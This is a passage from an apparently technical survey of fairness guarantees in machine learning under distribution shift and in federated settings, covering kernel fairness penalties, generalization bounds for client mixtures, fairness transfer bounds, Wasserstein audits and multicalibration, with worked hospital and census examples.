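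Their first version requires the features and groups of the whole target population. It estimates the chance of selection for each combination of features by dividing its count in the training data by its count in the target data. An adversary may then vary these estimates within a margin of error. With many features, the theoretical margin is too wide to be useful. For about 18,000 distinct training records and 90% confidence, the margin falls to 0.1 only if even the rarest combination appears about 1,300 times in the target data.

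The second version needs no target data, but it assumes much more about the selection. It sorts the training records into 300 clusters of similar people and assumes that everyone in a cluster had the same chance of selection, and that this chance was not too far from the average. The adversary then varies one weight per cluster. This works poorly if people in the same cluster had different chances of selection. For example, if selection depended on education, a cluster may contain people with similar ages and jobs but different levels of education.

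Du and Wu created such a bias by keeping 70% of the people in Adult with at least ten years of education and 30% of the rest. In the Dutch census data, they kept 75% of married people and 25% of unmarried people. These are the results on unselected test data:

| | Adult accuracy | Adult risk difference | Dutch accuracy | Dutch risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 78.8% | 0.123 | 68.2% | 0.101 |
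| With ordinary fairness constraint | 76.2% | 0.096 | 66.2% | 0.099 |
| First version (target features known) | 78.2% | 0.042 | 69.1% | 0.041 |
| Second version (clusters only) | 76.8% | 0.024 | 67.6% | 0.037 |

The ordinary constraint reduced the risk difference on the biased Adult training data to 0.023, but most of that improvement disappeared on the test data. Both of Du and Wu's versions stayed below 0.05. When they used the weights only in the loss, not in the fairness constraint, the risk difference rose to between 0.08 and 0.105.

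Knowing the target's features improved accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points on each dataset but did not improve parity, since the version without target data had the lower risk difference on both. On Adult, however, that version's accuracy was less than two points above the 75.2% that a constant prediction achieves on the full dataset.

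## Kernels as a measure of unfairness

The fairness constraints so far compare two rates or two average scores, but a kernel can compare the groups' whole distributions of scores. Here it measures how much a model's output depends on group membership, whereas in AgnosticFair it described possible target populations.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), used earlier as a distance between populations, can also compare the scores of two groups within one population. Its square is

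MMD² = average similarity within group 1 + average similarity within group 0 − 2 × average similarity between the groups

where the averages within a group include each score paired with itself. If both groups have the same distribution of scores, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only in that case.

Suppose group 1 has scores −3 and 3, group 0 has scores −1 and 1, and σ = 1. Both means are zero, so the decision-boundary covariance is zero. Scores 2 apart have a similarity of exp(−2) ≈ 0.135, and scores 4 or 6 apart have almost none. The average similarity is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.50 within group 1, (1 + 0.135)/2 ≈ 0.568 within group 0, and 0.068 between them. This gives MMD² = 0.50 + 0.568 − 2 × 0.068 ≈ 0.93. MMD² approaches its maximum of 2 only when the scores are nearly identical within each group and far apart between the groups.

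The difference in spread matters if the number of follow-up places changes. With a cutoff of 0, half of each group gets a place. If the hospitals have fewer places and raise the cutoff to 2, half of group 1 still gets a place, but nobody in group 0 does. Rychener and colleagues give the same reason for comparing whole distributions instead of averages.

The last three rows of this table come from the earlier discussion of the covariance:

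| Scores in group 1 | Scores in group 0 | Covariance | MMD² | Risk difference (cutoff 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, 3 | −1, 1 | 0 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, −3 | 3, −1, −1, −1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5, 5, 5, 1 | 7, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5, 5, −1, −1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The groups in the second row have the same mean and variance, and the MMD still separates them. But it doesn't track the risk difference at any one cutoff. The third row adds 4 to every score in the second, which leaves all the distances, and so the MMD, unchanged. An MMD of zero guarantees parity at every cutoff, so a developer who will use only one may give up accuracy for parity at cutoffs that don't matter.

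### The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion

MMD compares two groups. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) also works for attributes with many values, such as age. It uses one kernel for the similarity Kᵢⱼ of two people's scores and another for the similarity Lᵢⱼ of their attributes:

HSIC = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ K̃ᵢⱼ L̃ᵢⱼ

The tildes mean that each table of similarities has been centred, so every row and column averages zero. HSIC is large when people with similar attributes tend to have similar scores. With Gaussian kernels and unlimited data, it is zero only if scores and attributes are independent.

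The earlier measures are special cases of HSIC. If Lᵢⱼ = AᵢAⱼ and group 1 makes up a share π of the records, HSIC equals π²(1 − π)² × MMD². If the kernel on the scores is also a plain product, HSIC is the square of the decision-boundary covariance.

The factor π²(1 − π)² makes HSIC less sensitive to unfairness when one group is small. It is 0.0625 for two groups of equal size but only about 0.0001 if one group makes up 1% of the records. The same difference in scores then adds about 1/640 as much to the penalty, so a developer concerned about a small group should use MMD or rescale HSIC.

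Either measure can enter training as a penalty:

min over w of [ average loss(w) + c × MMD²(w) ]

Both are smooth in the parameters if the kernel and the model are, so gradient descent can reduce them. A larger c makes the groups' scores more alike but usually lowers accuracy somewhat. If the averages include only people with a positive outcome, the penalty promotes equal true positive rates instead of demographic parity.

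### Turning a kernel average into an ordinary average

MMD needs the similarity of every pair of people, including pairs whose records lie with different clients. Random features avoid this. They rely on the identity

cos(tz) cos(tz′) + sin(tz) sin(tz′) = cos(t(z − z′))

If t follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/σ, the average of the right-hand side over t is exactly the Gaussian similarity of z and z′. The server can therefore draw many frequencies t, compare the groups' average cosines and sines at each frequency, and average the squared differences.

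In the first example the sines cancel, leaving only the cosines. At t = 0.5 the average cosine is 0.07 in group 1 and 0.88 in group 0, so the squared difference is 0.65. The squared difference is 2.34 at t = 1 and 0.002 at t = 0.1. Its average over all frequencies is 0.93, as before, and an estimate from 500 frequencies would typically be within about 0.04 of that.

A round of training could then go as follows:

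1. The server sends out the model and a random seed, from which every client generates the same frequencies.
2. Each client adds up the cosines and sines of its scores, separately for each group, and counts the people in each group.
3. The server adds the clients' sums and counts, divides to get the averages m₁ and m₀, and sends back the group totals and the difference m₁ − m₀.
4. Each client works out how a change in the model would alter its own contribution to that difference, and adds the resulting gradient to the gradient of its loss.

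With 500 frequencies and two groups, a client uploads about 2,000 numbers per round, however many records it has. The clients' gradients add up to the exact gradient of the estimated penalty at the start of the round, but m₁ − m₀ goes out of date as the clients take local steps. Opposite gaps at different clients can cancel out, because the server adds the contributions before squaring.

The sums are not anonymous by themselves. If a client has only one member of group 1, its sums for that group reveal that person's score. Secure aggregation would hide each client's sums.

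### Federated methods

In *Group Fair Federated Learning via Stochastic Kernel Regularization*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) use HSIC as the penalty and approximate it with random features. They report that their method, KFFL, balances accuracy and fairness better than existing methods on standard regression and classification benchmarks, whether or not the clients' data are alike. A time-delayed variant needs fewer rounds of communication.

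The theory behind KFFL is weaker than these results. Arif (2025), in *DS FedProxGrad*, notes that the original proof shows only that training gets close to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, with the remaining distance set by noise in the gradients. Arif's analysis removes this gap in the limit, but a stationary point need not be the best model or a fair one.

The global penalty of Rychener and colleagues from the previous section is a squared MMD. Clients estimate it from the shared sample of predictions, without random features. For any score, a client can calculate

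C(score) = average similarity to group 0's sample − average similarity to group 1's sample

and the penalty pushes members of group 1 toward scores where C is high and members of group 0 toward scores where it is low. If clients add noise to the predictions they share, to protect privacy, the effect is the same on average as using a smoother kernel. With σ = 1 and normal noise of standard deviation 1, for example, the similarity between a noisy and an exact score averages that of a kernel with σ ≈ 1.41, scaled down by the same factor. The noise therefore makes small differences between the groups harder to see.

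Other federated methods use the same sums to compare clients instead of groups. *Robust and Communication-Efficient Federated Domain Adaptation via Random Features* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains a model for a client that has no recorded outcomes by making its learned features resemble those of the other clients. The size of each message about those features depends on the number of random features, not the number of records.

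In *Adaptive Personalized Federated Learning via Multi-task Averaging of Kernel Mean Embeddings*, Fermanian, Le Bars and Bellet (2026) have each client send its random-feature averages once, so that clients can estimate which others have similar data. In a simulation with 100 clients of 20 records each, drawn from three populations, 500 random features were enough to recover the three clusters. This result is also encouraging for fairness penalties, since clients may have few members of a group.

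### Classifiers trained later on the same features

A hospital network might train one encoder that turns each record into a list of learned features, and let every department build its own classifier on those features. If the features have the same distribution in both groups, all the classifiers satisfy demographic parity. In practice, the MMD between the two distributions will be small but not zero, and a small value can be misleading.

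Suppose the only feature is 0 for everyone in group 0 and 0.1 for everyone in group 1. With σ = 1, the MMD is about 0.10. A classifier with a cutoff of 0.05 still gives places to everyone in group 1 and no one in group 0, so the risk difference is 1.

Kong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes*, prove a bound that allows for this. Applied to two groups, it limits the gap in a classifier's average output to

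MMD + 2κ

where κ is the largest difference between the classifier and the closest function that the MMD takes into account. Those functions are smooth, so κ can be small for a classifier whose output changes gradually. For the cutoff at 0.05, κ must be at least 0.45, and the bound says nothing useful. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only for smooth models.

The total variation distance, which is half the total absolute difference between two distributions, does limit the gap of every classifier. It equals 1 in this example. But it is hard to estimate with many features, so researchers often train a classifier to guess people's group from the features and see how well it does.

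Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025), in *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers*, ran this test on Adult, with sex as the group. One of their methods uses average cosines and sines at random frequencies to push each group's features toward the same normal distribution. A simpler one matches only means and variances. The "earlier method" below is one of those they compared against:

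| | Accuracy on income | Logistic regression guessing sex | Deeper networks guessing sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 84.8% | 69.5% | 85.2% |
| Random frequencies | 85.0% | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| Means and variances | 85.0% | 51.7% | 57.5% |

Random guessing scores 50%. The new methods hide sex far better without losing accuracy, but 57.5% is not negligible. If both sexes count equally in that figure, the network that achieved it is a classifier with a risk difference of 2 × 0.575 − 1 = 0.15.

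Sinigaglia and colleagues also prove that if the groups' features have equal means, the best logistic regression for predicting group membership gives those features zero weight. This doesn't guarantee parity, because a department would train its logistic regression to predict the outcome, not group membership. In the second row of the table of scores, the groups' scores have equal means and variances, but a model with those scores has a risk difference of 0.50.

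### The choice of kernel and width

Kong and colleagues designed their method, FREM, for attributes such as age. Few people share an exact age, so FREM compares the features of people of similar age with everyone's features and averages the resulting MMDs over all ages. They tested it on Adult, where the attribute was age, and on crime rates in US communities, where it was the share of Black residents. FREM gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than methods that split the attribute into two groups. Splitting the attribute into more groups stopped helping after about ten groups on Adult and three on the crime data.

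Replacing the Gaussian kernel with a triangular or an Epanechnikov one (a parabola cut off at zero), or varying σ between 0.8 and 1.5, changed the results little. This is reassuring for developers who cannot test many kernels, but the largest σ was less than twice the smallest. The comparison also covers many penalty strengths c, so a kernel that merely shrinks the MMD can do equally well with a larger c. The Epanechnikov kernel is also not positive definite, so the MMD computed with it is not a true distance, and its good results lack the usual guarantee.

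Larger changes in width matter a great deal. The first column of results below is for the groups in the first example, and the second is for scores of −1 and 1 in one group and 0 and 2 in the other:

| σ | MMD², different spreads | MMD², different means |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.0000005 | 0.0001 |

A very wide kernel in effect compares only means, so it has the same weakness as the covariance. A very narrow kernel treats any two noticeably different scores as completely different. Moving them slightly closer doesn't lower the penalty, so gradient descent has no direction to follow.

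If the kernel width σ is fixed, an encoder can also lower the MMD by shrinking the features, which removes no information. Dividing every feature by ten has much the same effect as using a kernel ten times as wide, and a later classifier can multiply the features by ten again. A developer can prevent this by fixing the scale of the features or by tying σ to the typical distance between feature vectors.

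### Adding an adversary over targets

MMD and HSIC describe the population on which the developer measures them. Suppose a model gives a score of −1 to patients under 65 and 1 to those 65 or over. If both groups have the same mix of ages in the training data, the MMD is zero. In the town where three quarters of group 1 and a quarter of group 0 are that old, MMD² is 0.43.

The fairness methods in this section penalise unfairness on one population. Extending them to every mixture of clients is fairly easy when there are few clients. As Fermanian and colleagues use in their own method, the random-feature average of a mixture is the weighted sum of the clients' averages. For group a, the weights must also reflect how many of its members each client has:

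mₐ(λ) = Σₖ λₖPₐₖmₐₖ / Σₖ λₖPₐₖ

where mₐₖ is the group's average at client k and Pₐₖ its share of that client's records. With three hospitals, a server could check all 5,151 mixtures in steps of one percentage point without contacting them again. In the previous section's three-hospital example, where the model passed every local test and the pooled one, this search would find the unfair mix of hospitals A and B. But the server would need each hospital's own averages, so it could not use secure aggregation to hide them.

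Kernel weights on individual records are harder to handle because each client would have to send separate sums for every neighbourhood. With 200 neighbourhoods, two groups and 500 frequencies, that is 400,000 numbers per round, which is manageable for a large neural network but excessive for a logistic regression with 40 parameters.

The adversary's problem also becomes harder. AgnosticFair's covariance is linear in the adversary's coefficients, so a linear program can handle it. The squared MMD is convex in them once the groups' total weights are fixed, and maximizing a convex function can require checking a huge number of corners of the feasible region. A faster search might miss the worst population and understate the unfairness. If only a few cutoffs matter, the server could instead use the linear programs of Mandal and colleagues to find the worst risk difference at each one. With either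 measure, the adversary must look for the most unfair population, whereas AgnosticFair's adversary must stay within the fairness constraint.

Sampling error limits how far a search for the worst population can go. With a Gaussian kernel, two random samples of 100 people from the same population have an average MMD² of up to 0.02. If uneven weights reduce each sample's effective size to 10, the average can reach 0.2, and an adversary that chooses the weights based on the data can raise it further. Training would then penalise the model for chance differences between the groups, unless the developer limits the weights or checks the worst population on fresh records.

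## What can be guaranteed for people the training data did not represent

The hospitals' model may serve a region with a different mix of the same kinds of patients, a third hospital that resembles the first two, or people unlike anyone either hospital has treated. A developer can guarantee quite a lot about a new mix and somewhat less about a new hospital. Any guarantee for people unlike anyone in the data depends on an assumption that the data can't confirm.

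### A new mix of known clients

Agnostic training lowers the worst loss on the training records, but a model usually does worse on new people, even when they come from the same clients. Mohri and colleagues limit how much worse. Suppose that every loss lies between 0 and M, and that client k supplies nₖ of the n records. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model and every mixture λ in Λ satisfy

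true loss ≤ training loss + 2R(λ) + Mε + M √( s(λ) log(N/δ) / 2n )

Both losses are averages over the mixture.

R(λ) measures how flexible the models are. If we give each record a random plus or minus sign and pick the model whose weighted losses best match the signs, R(λ) is the average strength of that match. Models that can match random signs can also fit accidents of the training data, so a low training loss is weaker evidence that they will do well on new data.

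The terms ε and N arise because Λ usually contains infinitely many mixtures. The proof uses a finite grid of N mixtures, and Mε accounts for the error from rounding any other mixture to the nearest one on the grid.

The last term contains the skewness of the mixture:

s(λ) = Σₖ λₖ² / (nₖ/n)

Replacing one record at client k changes the weighted loss by at most λₖM/nₖ, so a client with a large weight and few records makes the result depend heavily on a few people. The skewness adds up the squares of these effects, on a scale where mixing the clients by size gives 1. Dividing n by the skewness gives the same effective sample size as the formula in the first section. These are the values for the two hospitals at 95% confidence, with losses of at most 1 and without the complexity and grid terms:

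| Rural share of the target | Skewness | Effective records | Last term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (as in training) | 1.0 | 10,000 | 0.012 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 6,900 | 0.015 |
| 60% | 3.8 | 2,600 | 0.024 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 1,000 | 0.039 |

In the Adult experiment, a population made up entirely of people with doctorates has a skewness of 32,561/413 ≈ 79, and the effective sample is just the 413 training records from such people. The last term is then about 0.06, compared with 0.007 for the pool. (The paper prints the highest skewness over all mixtures as the maximum of 1/nₖ, but its own definition gives n/nₖ.)

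The terms left out of these figures can be much larger. Mohri and colleagues give an upper limit on R(λ) for a loss that is −1 for a correct prediction and 1 for a mistake. The limit depends on the VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility, which is 41 for a linear classifier with 40 features. For the doctorate holders, the limit on 2R(λ) is about 2.5, which exceeds the loss's full range of 2, so the bound guarantees nothing. The corresponding limit for the pool is about 0.28.

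A developer can get a tighter guarantee by measuring the finished model's loss on records that were set aside. With 100 such records from each of Adult's two clients, there is at most a 5% chance that the true loss at either client exceeds the measured loss by more than 0.14. This bound has no complexity term because the records were not used to choose the model. It also holds for every mixture of the two clients.

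The client with the fewest records limits what a developer can guarantee. This is why Ro and colleagues group phones into a few large domains. Their bound depends on the number of records in the smallest domain and grows with the number of domains.

The distributionally robust method of Liu and colleagues, which surrounds each client's records with a Wasserstein ball, comes with a different guarantee. If every ball contains its client's true distribution, the worst loss over all mixtures of the balls is an upper limit on the true loss. Suppose each ball has a 95% chance of containing the truth. With 30 clients, the chance that all of them do is only 21%, so each ball needs a confidence of about 99.8% to reach 95% overall. (If the clients are very similar, one good ball can be enough, because it contains all of their distributions.)

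Their theorem also limits how pessimistic the guarantee can be. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, the largest radius is r, and no two clients are more than D apart, then the true loss is at most L(2r + D) below the guaranteed figure. With L = 0.01, r = 3 and D = 20, the gap is at most 0.26. More records can shrink only the 0.06 that comes from the radius. The remaining 0.20 comes from differences between the clients, and Liu and colleagues suggest narrowing the set of allowed weights when that part dominates.

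The radius shrinks very slowly as records are added if each record contains many numbers. With four numbers per record, halving the radius can take 16 times as many records. With 40, it takes 2⁴⁰ times as many, or about a trillion. A developer with ordinary hospital records would have to choose the radius by judgment, and the formal guarantee would no longer apply.

### A new client close to the known ones

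A third hospital's patients may not match any mixture of the first two. Corollary 4 in the paper by Mohri and colleagues allows for this by adding one more term to the bound:

M × (distance from the target to the nearest mixture in Λ)

The distance is the total absolute difference between the two distributions, which ranges from 0 to 2. Half of it would be enough, because the average of a loss between 0 and M can differ between two distributions by at most M times half the distance.

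This term quickly becomes too large to be useful. Suppose each record consists of independent yes/no features, each present in 50% of patients in the nearest mixture and 60% of patients at the new hospital.

| Number of features | Distance | Largest possible rise in a loss between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 1.37 | 0.69 |

No single feature changes much, but with 40 features the corollary adds 0.95 to a loss that can't exceed 1. Trivial differences in how data are recorded can have the same effect. Suppose the known hospitals record a blood result in whole units and the new one records it to one decimal place. Nine tenths of the new hospital's values may never have occurred in the known hospitals' data, which would make the distance at least 1.8 even if the patients are identical.

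The Wasserstein distance handles such cases better because it accounts for how far apart the values are. If the relation between features and outcome stays the same, the average loss rises by at most the distance times the maximum change in loss per unit change in the features. For example, if the loss changes by at most 0.01 per year of age, and the original patients' ages would have to shift by 15 years on average to match the new patients' age distribution, the average loss rises by at most 0.15.

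*TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) estimates this product from samples of both populations, as part of a check on whether an updated model is safe to install. It sets the sensitivity to a high percentile, such as the 99th, of how steeply the loss changes at held-out records. This is practical but weakens the guarantee, which holds only if that percentile is an upper limit. The loss could change more steeply at the remaining 1% of records, or in places between the old patients and the new ones.

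### Clients as a sample from a larger population

If many clients take part in training, a developer can treat them as a random sample of all the clients that might use the model. *Generalization Bounds for Federated Learning* (Hu, Li and Liu, 2023) analyses this case by comparing the trained model's average loss over the whole population of clients with that of the best single model. The difference between the two losses comes from two kinds of sampling error, one from having a limited number of records and the other from having a limited number of clients.

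With K clients, N records each and losses of at most 1, the main terms at 95% confidence are √(log 40 / 2KN) for the records and √(log 40 / 2K) for the clients. Further terms shrink at the same rates and grow with the flexibility of the models. With 1,000 records per client, the main terms are:

| Clients in training | Error from few records | Error from few clients |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.43 |
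| 100 | 0.004 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.01 |

More records per client would not change the last column. A phone keyboard with 10,000 clients can therefore offer a useful guarantee to phones that took no part in training, but a network of ten hospitals can't. Hu, Li and Liu prove that the second error shrinks like 1/K instead of 1/√K for some losses, including the squared error with suitable models.

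*Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025) uses the term "participation gap" for the difference in loss between clients that took part in training and clients that did not. It shows that privacy constraints can imply guarantees about this gap. The intuition is that if the finished model reveals almost nothing about which clients took part, it can't be much better for those clients than for similar ones that stayed out. *A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning* (2026) builds on the same distinction, which earlier researchers had introduced and measured on image datasets.

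Hu, Li and Liu point out that their theorem bounds only the average loss over clients. An average loss of 0.1 can mean a loss of 1 at one client in ten and zero at the other nine. They also note that if clients differ greatly, even the best single model does badly, so performing nearly as well as that model does not ensure a low loss.

For minimax fairness, the developer wants to know how high the loss could be for a new client. If 19 clients are kept out of training and used only for testing, and they and one new client are all random draws from the same population, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest loss. The chance that the new client does worse than all 19 is at most 5%. Thousands of test records from two hospitals would not support the same conclusion, because they contain only two draws from the population of hospitals.

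All of this assumes that clients join at random. If hospitals with good digital records join first, for example, the clients left out may differ systematically from those in the sample.

### How far a fairness gap can move

The guarantees so far concern loss. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, limit how much the risk difference of a finished model can change. Write βₐ for group a's rate of positive predictions in training and θₐ(x) for the weights that turn the group's training distribution into its target distribution. Then

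RD on the target ≤ RD in training + Σₐ √( βₐ(1 − βₐ) × variance of θₐ )

This is because the change in a group's rate equals the covariance between the weights and the model's decisions. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and a yes/no decision with rate βₐ has variance βₐ(1 − βₐ).

The model gives places to 20% of patients under 65 and 60% of older ones. In training, a quarter of each group is 65 or over, so both groups have a rate of 30%. In the town where three quarters of group 1 are 65 or over, the weights for group 1 are 3 for older patients and 1/3 for younger ones, with a variance of 1.33. The formula gives an upper bound of √(0.3 × 0.7 × 1.33) ≈ 0.53 on the risk difference, while the true difference is 0.20. The bound is loose because it assumes that decisions follow the weights as closely as possible. A developer who knows that only the age mix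 will change can replace the variance of the decisions with the variance of the rates across age bands, which is 0.03. The formula then gives exactly 0.20.

For a mixture of clients, the variance of the weights equals the skewness minus 1, so the skewness limits both how precisely the loss can be measured and how far the fairness gap can move. Guaranteeing a small gap requires very little variance. If both groups have a rate of 30% and the risk difference in training is zero, the bound stays below 0.05 only if the variance in each group is below 0.003, so the weights can typically differ from 1 by only about 5%.

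Chen and colleagues state this theorem for covariate shift. But the derivation doesn't involve outcomes, so the bound holds even if the relation between features and outcome changes.

They also study label shift, where the share of people with each outcome changes but the features of people with a given outcome do not. True and false positive rates then stay the same, so a model that satisfies equalized odds in training still satisfies it on the target. The risk difference can rise by at most

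Σₐ (change in group a's share of positive outcomes) × |true positive rate − false positive rate|

In the first section's example, the model had a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, and a risk difference of 0.18. Suppose the share of patients who come back falls from 20% to 10% in group 0 and rises from 50% to 60% in group 1. The formula's upper limit on the increase in risk difference is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.12, and the risk difference rises by that full amount, to 0.30. If both shares rose by 10 points, the risk difference would stay the same, but the limit would still be 0.12 because the formula does not account for the direction of each change.

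The possible increase is larger when the model separates the two outcomes better. The share of any change in outcome rates that the model passes on ranges from none for random guessing to all for a perfect predictor. Chen and colleagues describe this as a direct trade-off between accuracy and guarantees that fairness will carry over.

Chen and colleagues compared their covariate-shift and label-shift bounds with US census survey data on about 1.6 million people, using models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Differences between states looked mostly like covariate shift, and changes within a state from 2014 to 2018 looked mostly like label shift. The label-shift bound overestimated the change over time but had the right order of magnitude. The covariate-shift bound for demographic parity was useful only for some model cutoffs. They warn that handling a mixture of the two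 shifts requires information that their bounds don't provide.

### Wasserstein audits

A developer who can't say how the target population will differ from the data may still be willing to assume that the difference will be small. *From Fragile to Certified* audits a finished classifier by calculating its largest fairness gap over all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the data. The classifier passes if that gap is at most ε.

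The calculation is simplest when no person's features may move farther than the radius. The adversary then moves members of one group across the decision boundary into acceptance and members of the other group across it into rejection. Suppose both groups have an acceptance rate of 30%, 4% of group 0 were rejected but are within the radius of the boundary, and 3% of group 1 were accepted but are within the radius. The adversary can open a gap of 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07 in favour of group 0. The audit repeats the calculation with the groups' roles swapped and keeps the larger gap.

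If the radius limits the average movement instead, the adversary has a limited total to divide among people. Changing a person's decision uses up their distance to the boundary, raised to a chosen power, and shifts their group's rate by one divided by the group's size. The best strategy is to start with the people who give the largest shift relative to the amount used. In a population of 100 with a minority of 10, changing one minority member's decision shifts that group's rate by 10 points, while changing one majority member's shifts the other rate by 1.1 points. The adversary may therefore choose a minority member over a majority member even when the minority member is four times as far from the boundary.

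Small minorities are harder to certify for this reason. A sufficient condition for passing is that

gap in the data + (share of all people within the radius of the boundary) / (share of the smaller group) ≤ ε

If 2% of people are that close to the boundary, the second term is 0.04 for groups of equal size but 0.40 for a minority of 5%.

The adversary can change people's features but not their group or recorded outcome, so every distribution in the ball has the same share of each combination of group and outcome as the data. The certificate does not cover populations with other shares, such as the one in the label-shift example.

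Part of the audit's radius also has to cover sampling error. The finite-sample theorem shows that, with enough records, the worst gap over the ball is at least as large as the true gap in the sampled population. The radius this requires shrinks like one over the square root of the number of records. That is much faster than the radius of Liu and colleagues shrinks, because the ball only needs to produce a large enough gap, not to contain the true distribution. Only the rest of the radius protects against a change in the population.

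In an experiment with home-equity credit data, researchers trained a classifier on 1,000 records in each of 10,000 runs and compared the audited gap with the gap on the full dataset. The audited gap was usually larger, as intended. But the full dataset has the same distribution as the samples, so the experiment tests protection against sampling error, not against a new population.

### One predictor for many targets

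Minimax methods accept a worse result on likely targets to do better on the worst-case target. In *Universal adaptability*, Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) avoid this trade-off by pursuing the more modest goal of estimating an average outcome, such as the share of patients in a new town who will come back. They use outcomes from the training population and only features from the town. The usual approach estimates a new reweighting function for each town, but they build a single predictor that works for many towns.

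Their predictor p(x) is multicalibrated. This means that its predictions are right on average under every weighting θ in a chosen class, even among people who receive the same prediction. The first part already gives

average of θ(x) × (y − p(x)) over the training population = 0

If θ is the correct weight for some town, the left-hand side is the town's average outcome minus its average prediction. The hospitals can therefore estimate the town's average outcome correctly by averaging the predictions for its patients, without calculating θ.

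Suppose again that 10% of 25-year-old patients come back, 20% of 45-year-olds and 60% of 65-year-olds, and that the training population has equal numbers of each. Predicting 30% for everyone is right on average in training but 30 points too low in a town of 65-year-olds. MCBoost, which Kim and Kern (2022) present for this purpose, searches for weightings under which the predictions are wrong on average and corrects them. Here it would raise the predictions for 65-year-olds to 60%, then lower those for the other two ages to 10% and 20%. The average prediction would then be right for any mix of the three ages.

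The kernel weights of AgnosticFair are convenient because every θ is a weighted sum of the same 200 kernels. If the prediction errors average zero when weighted by each kernel, they also average zero when weighted by any θ. A logistic regression that includes the 200 kernel scores among its features automatically meets all 200 conditions on the training data, provided its parameters are not penalized. The guarantee still covers only populations the kernels can represent, so badly placed centres would leave out the same people as before.

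Kim and colleagues report that their approach competes with methods tailored to each target, both in theory and in practice. Its guarantee covers only averages, so predictions for individuals may be poor, and using the model to give places to everyone above a cutoff may still treat groups unequally. However, the hospitals can estimate quantities that depend on outcomes, such as each group's true positive rate in the new town, before anyone there has had time to come back. This requires the class of weightings to also account for group membership and the model's decisions.

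### People outside the data

Suppose that no patient in the training data is over 80, but a third of the patients in the new town are. Now consider two possible worlds that differ only in whether all patients over 80 come back within thirty days or none do. The hospitals collect the same records in both worlds.

Any training method produces the same model in both worlds, because the training records are the same. If the model predicts a return for a share r of the patients over 80, its error rate on them is 1 − r in the world where they all come back and r in the world where none do. These rates add up to 1, so in one of the worlds the model is wrong about at least half of these patients, or a sixth of the town.

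The argument applies to every method in the earlier sections and to any number of training records. Guessing at random gives an error rate of 50% in both worlds, so the developer can guarantee that rate but nothing lower. Adversarial training with an uncertainty set that contains both worlds can't improve the guarantee, because no model has a worst-case error across the two worlds below 50% on these patients.

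Less extreme worlds give a smaller unavoidable error. If 20% of patients over 80 come back in one world and 40% in the other, any single prediction of the rate is off by at least 10 percentage points in one of them. But ruling out the extreme worlds, even if they seem unrealistic, requires knowledge from outside the data. For example, a doctor might say that the rate of return changes by at most one percentage point per year of age. If the rate is 40% at age 80, it must then be between 30% and 50% at 90, so a prediction of 40% at 90 is off by at most 10 points. The kernel and Wasserstein methods that extend beyond the data rely on similar smoothness assumptions, but about the loss rather than the rate of return.

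Part of the argument does not apply to demographic parity, because the hospitals can measure the gap directly if they know the features and group membership of the town's older patients. If they don't, and the model would accept some kinds of patients over 80 and reject others, then all the older members of group 1 could be of an accepted kind and all those of group 0 of a rejected kind, which would make the risk difference among them 1.

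Equal true positive rates cannot be guaranteed even when the features are known. Suppose the model accepts some of group 1's older patients and rejects the rest. If only the accepted patients come back, the group's true positive rate is 1, and if only the rejected ones do, it is 0. Whatever group 0's rate is, it differs from group 1's by at least 0.5 in one of these cases.

### Changed relations and unrecorded groups

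The same reasoning applies when the new patients look exactly like the old ones but the relation between features and outcome may have changed. The relation could be the same in the new town as in training, or every outcome could be reversed, so that patients who would have come back stay away and the rest come back. The training records and the features of the town's patients would be the same in both cases, so they can't be used to distinguish them. A model with an error rate of 10% in one case has an error rate of 90% in the other.

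A limit on the change again makes a guarantee possible. If the chance of returning differs between two towns by at most 5 percentage points for every kind of patient, the average loss, measured from 0 to 1, can rise by at most 0.05. The hospitals might be able to justify this limit when the towns have similar health services, but not when one has just started sending nurses to patients' homes.

Even without any distribution shift, the records do not determine a model's error rate on a group whose membership nobody recorded. Suppose a model is wrong about 13% of patients, and an unrecorded religious minority makes up 10% of all patients. The minority may have the same error rate as everyone else, or the model may be wrong about every member, and the records would be identical in both cases. If the minority made up 20% of patients, its highest possible error rate would be 13/20, or 65%.

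This worst case is the CVaR, the average loss of the worst-off fraction, which some of the earlier methods minimise. It is the best possible guarantee for a group of known size and unknown membership, since that group could consist of exactly the worst-off people. Demographic parity is just as uncertain. If the model gives places to 30% of all patients, everyone in a hidden tenth of them may get one, compared with 22% of the others.

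### Which premises a developer can test

Each guarantee depends on an assumption about the target population. The developer can test some of these assumptions with the features of people in the new town, but testing others requires those people's outcomes.

| Guarantee | Premise | Possible test before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on any mix of clients | The target is a mixture of the clients' present populations | Target features can refute it, but only outcomes can test the relation between features and outcome |
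| Loss within a set distance of the clients | The target is no farther away than that | Target features allow an estimate if the relation is unchanged |
| Average loss over new clients | Training clients are a random sample of all clients | Comparing clients that joined with clients that didn't |
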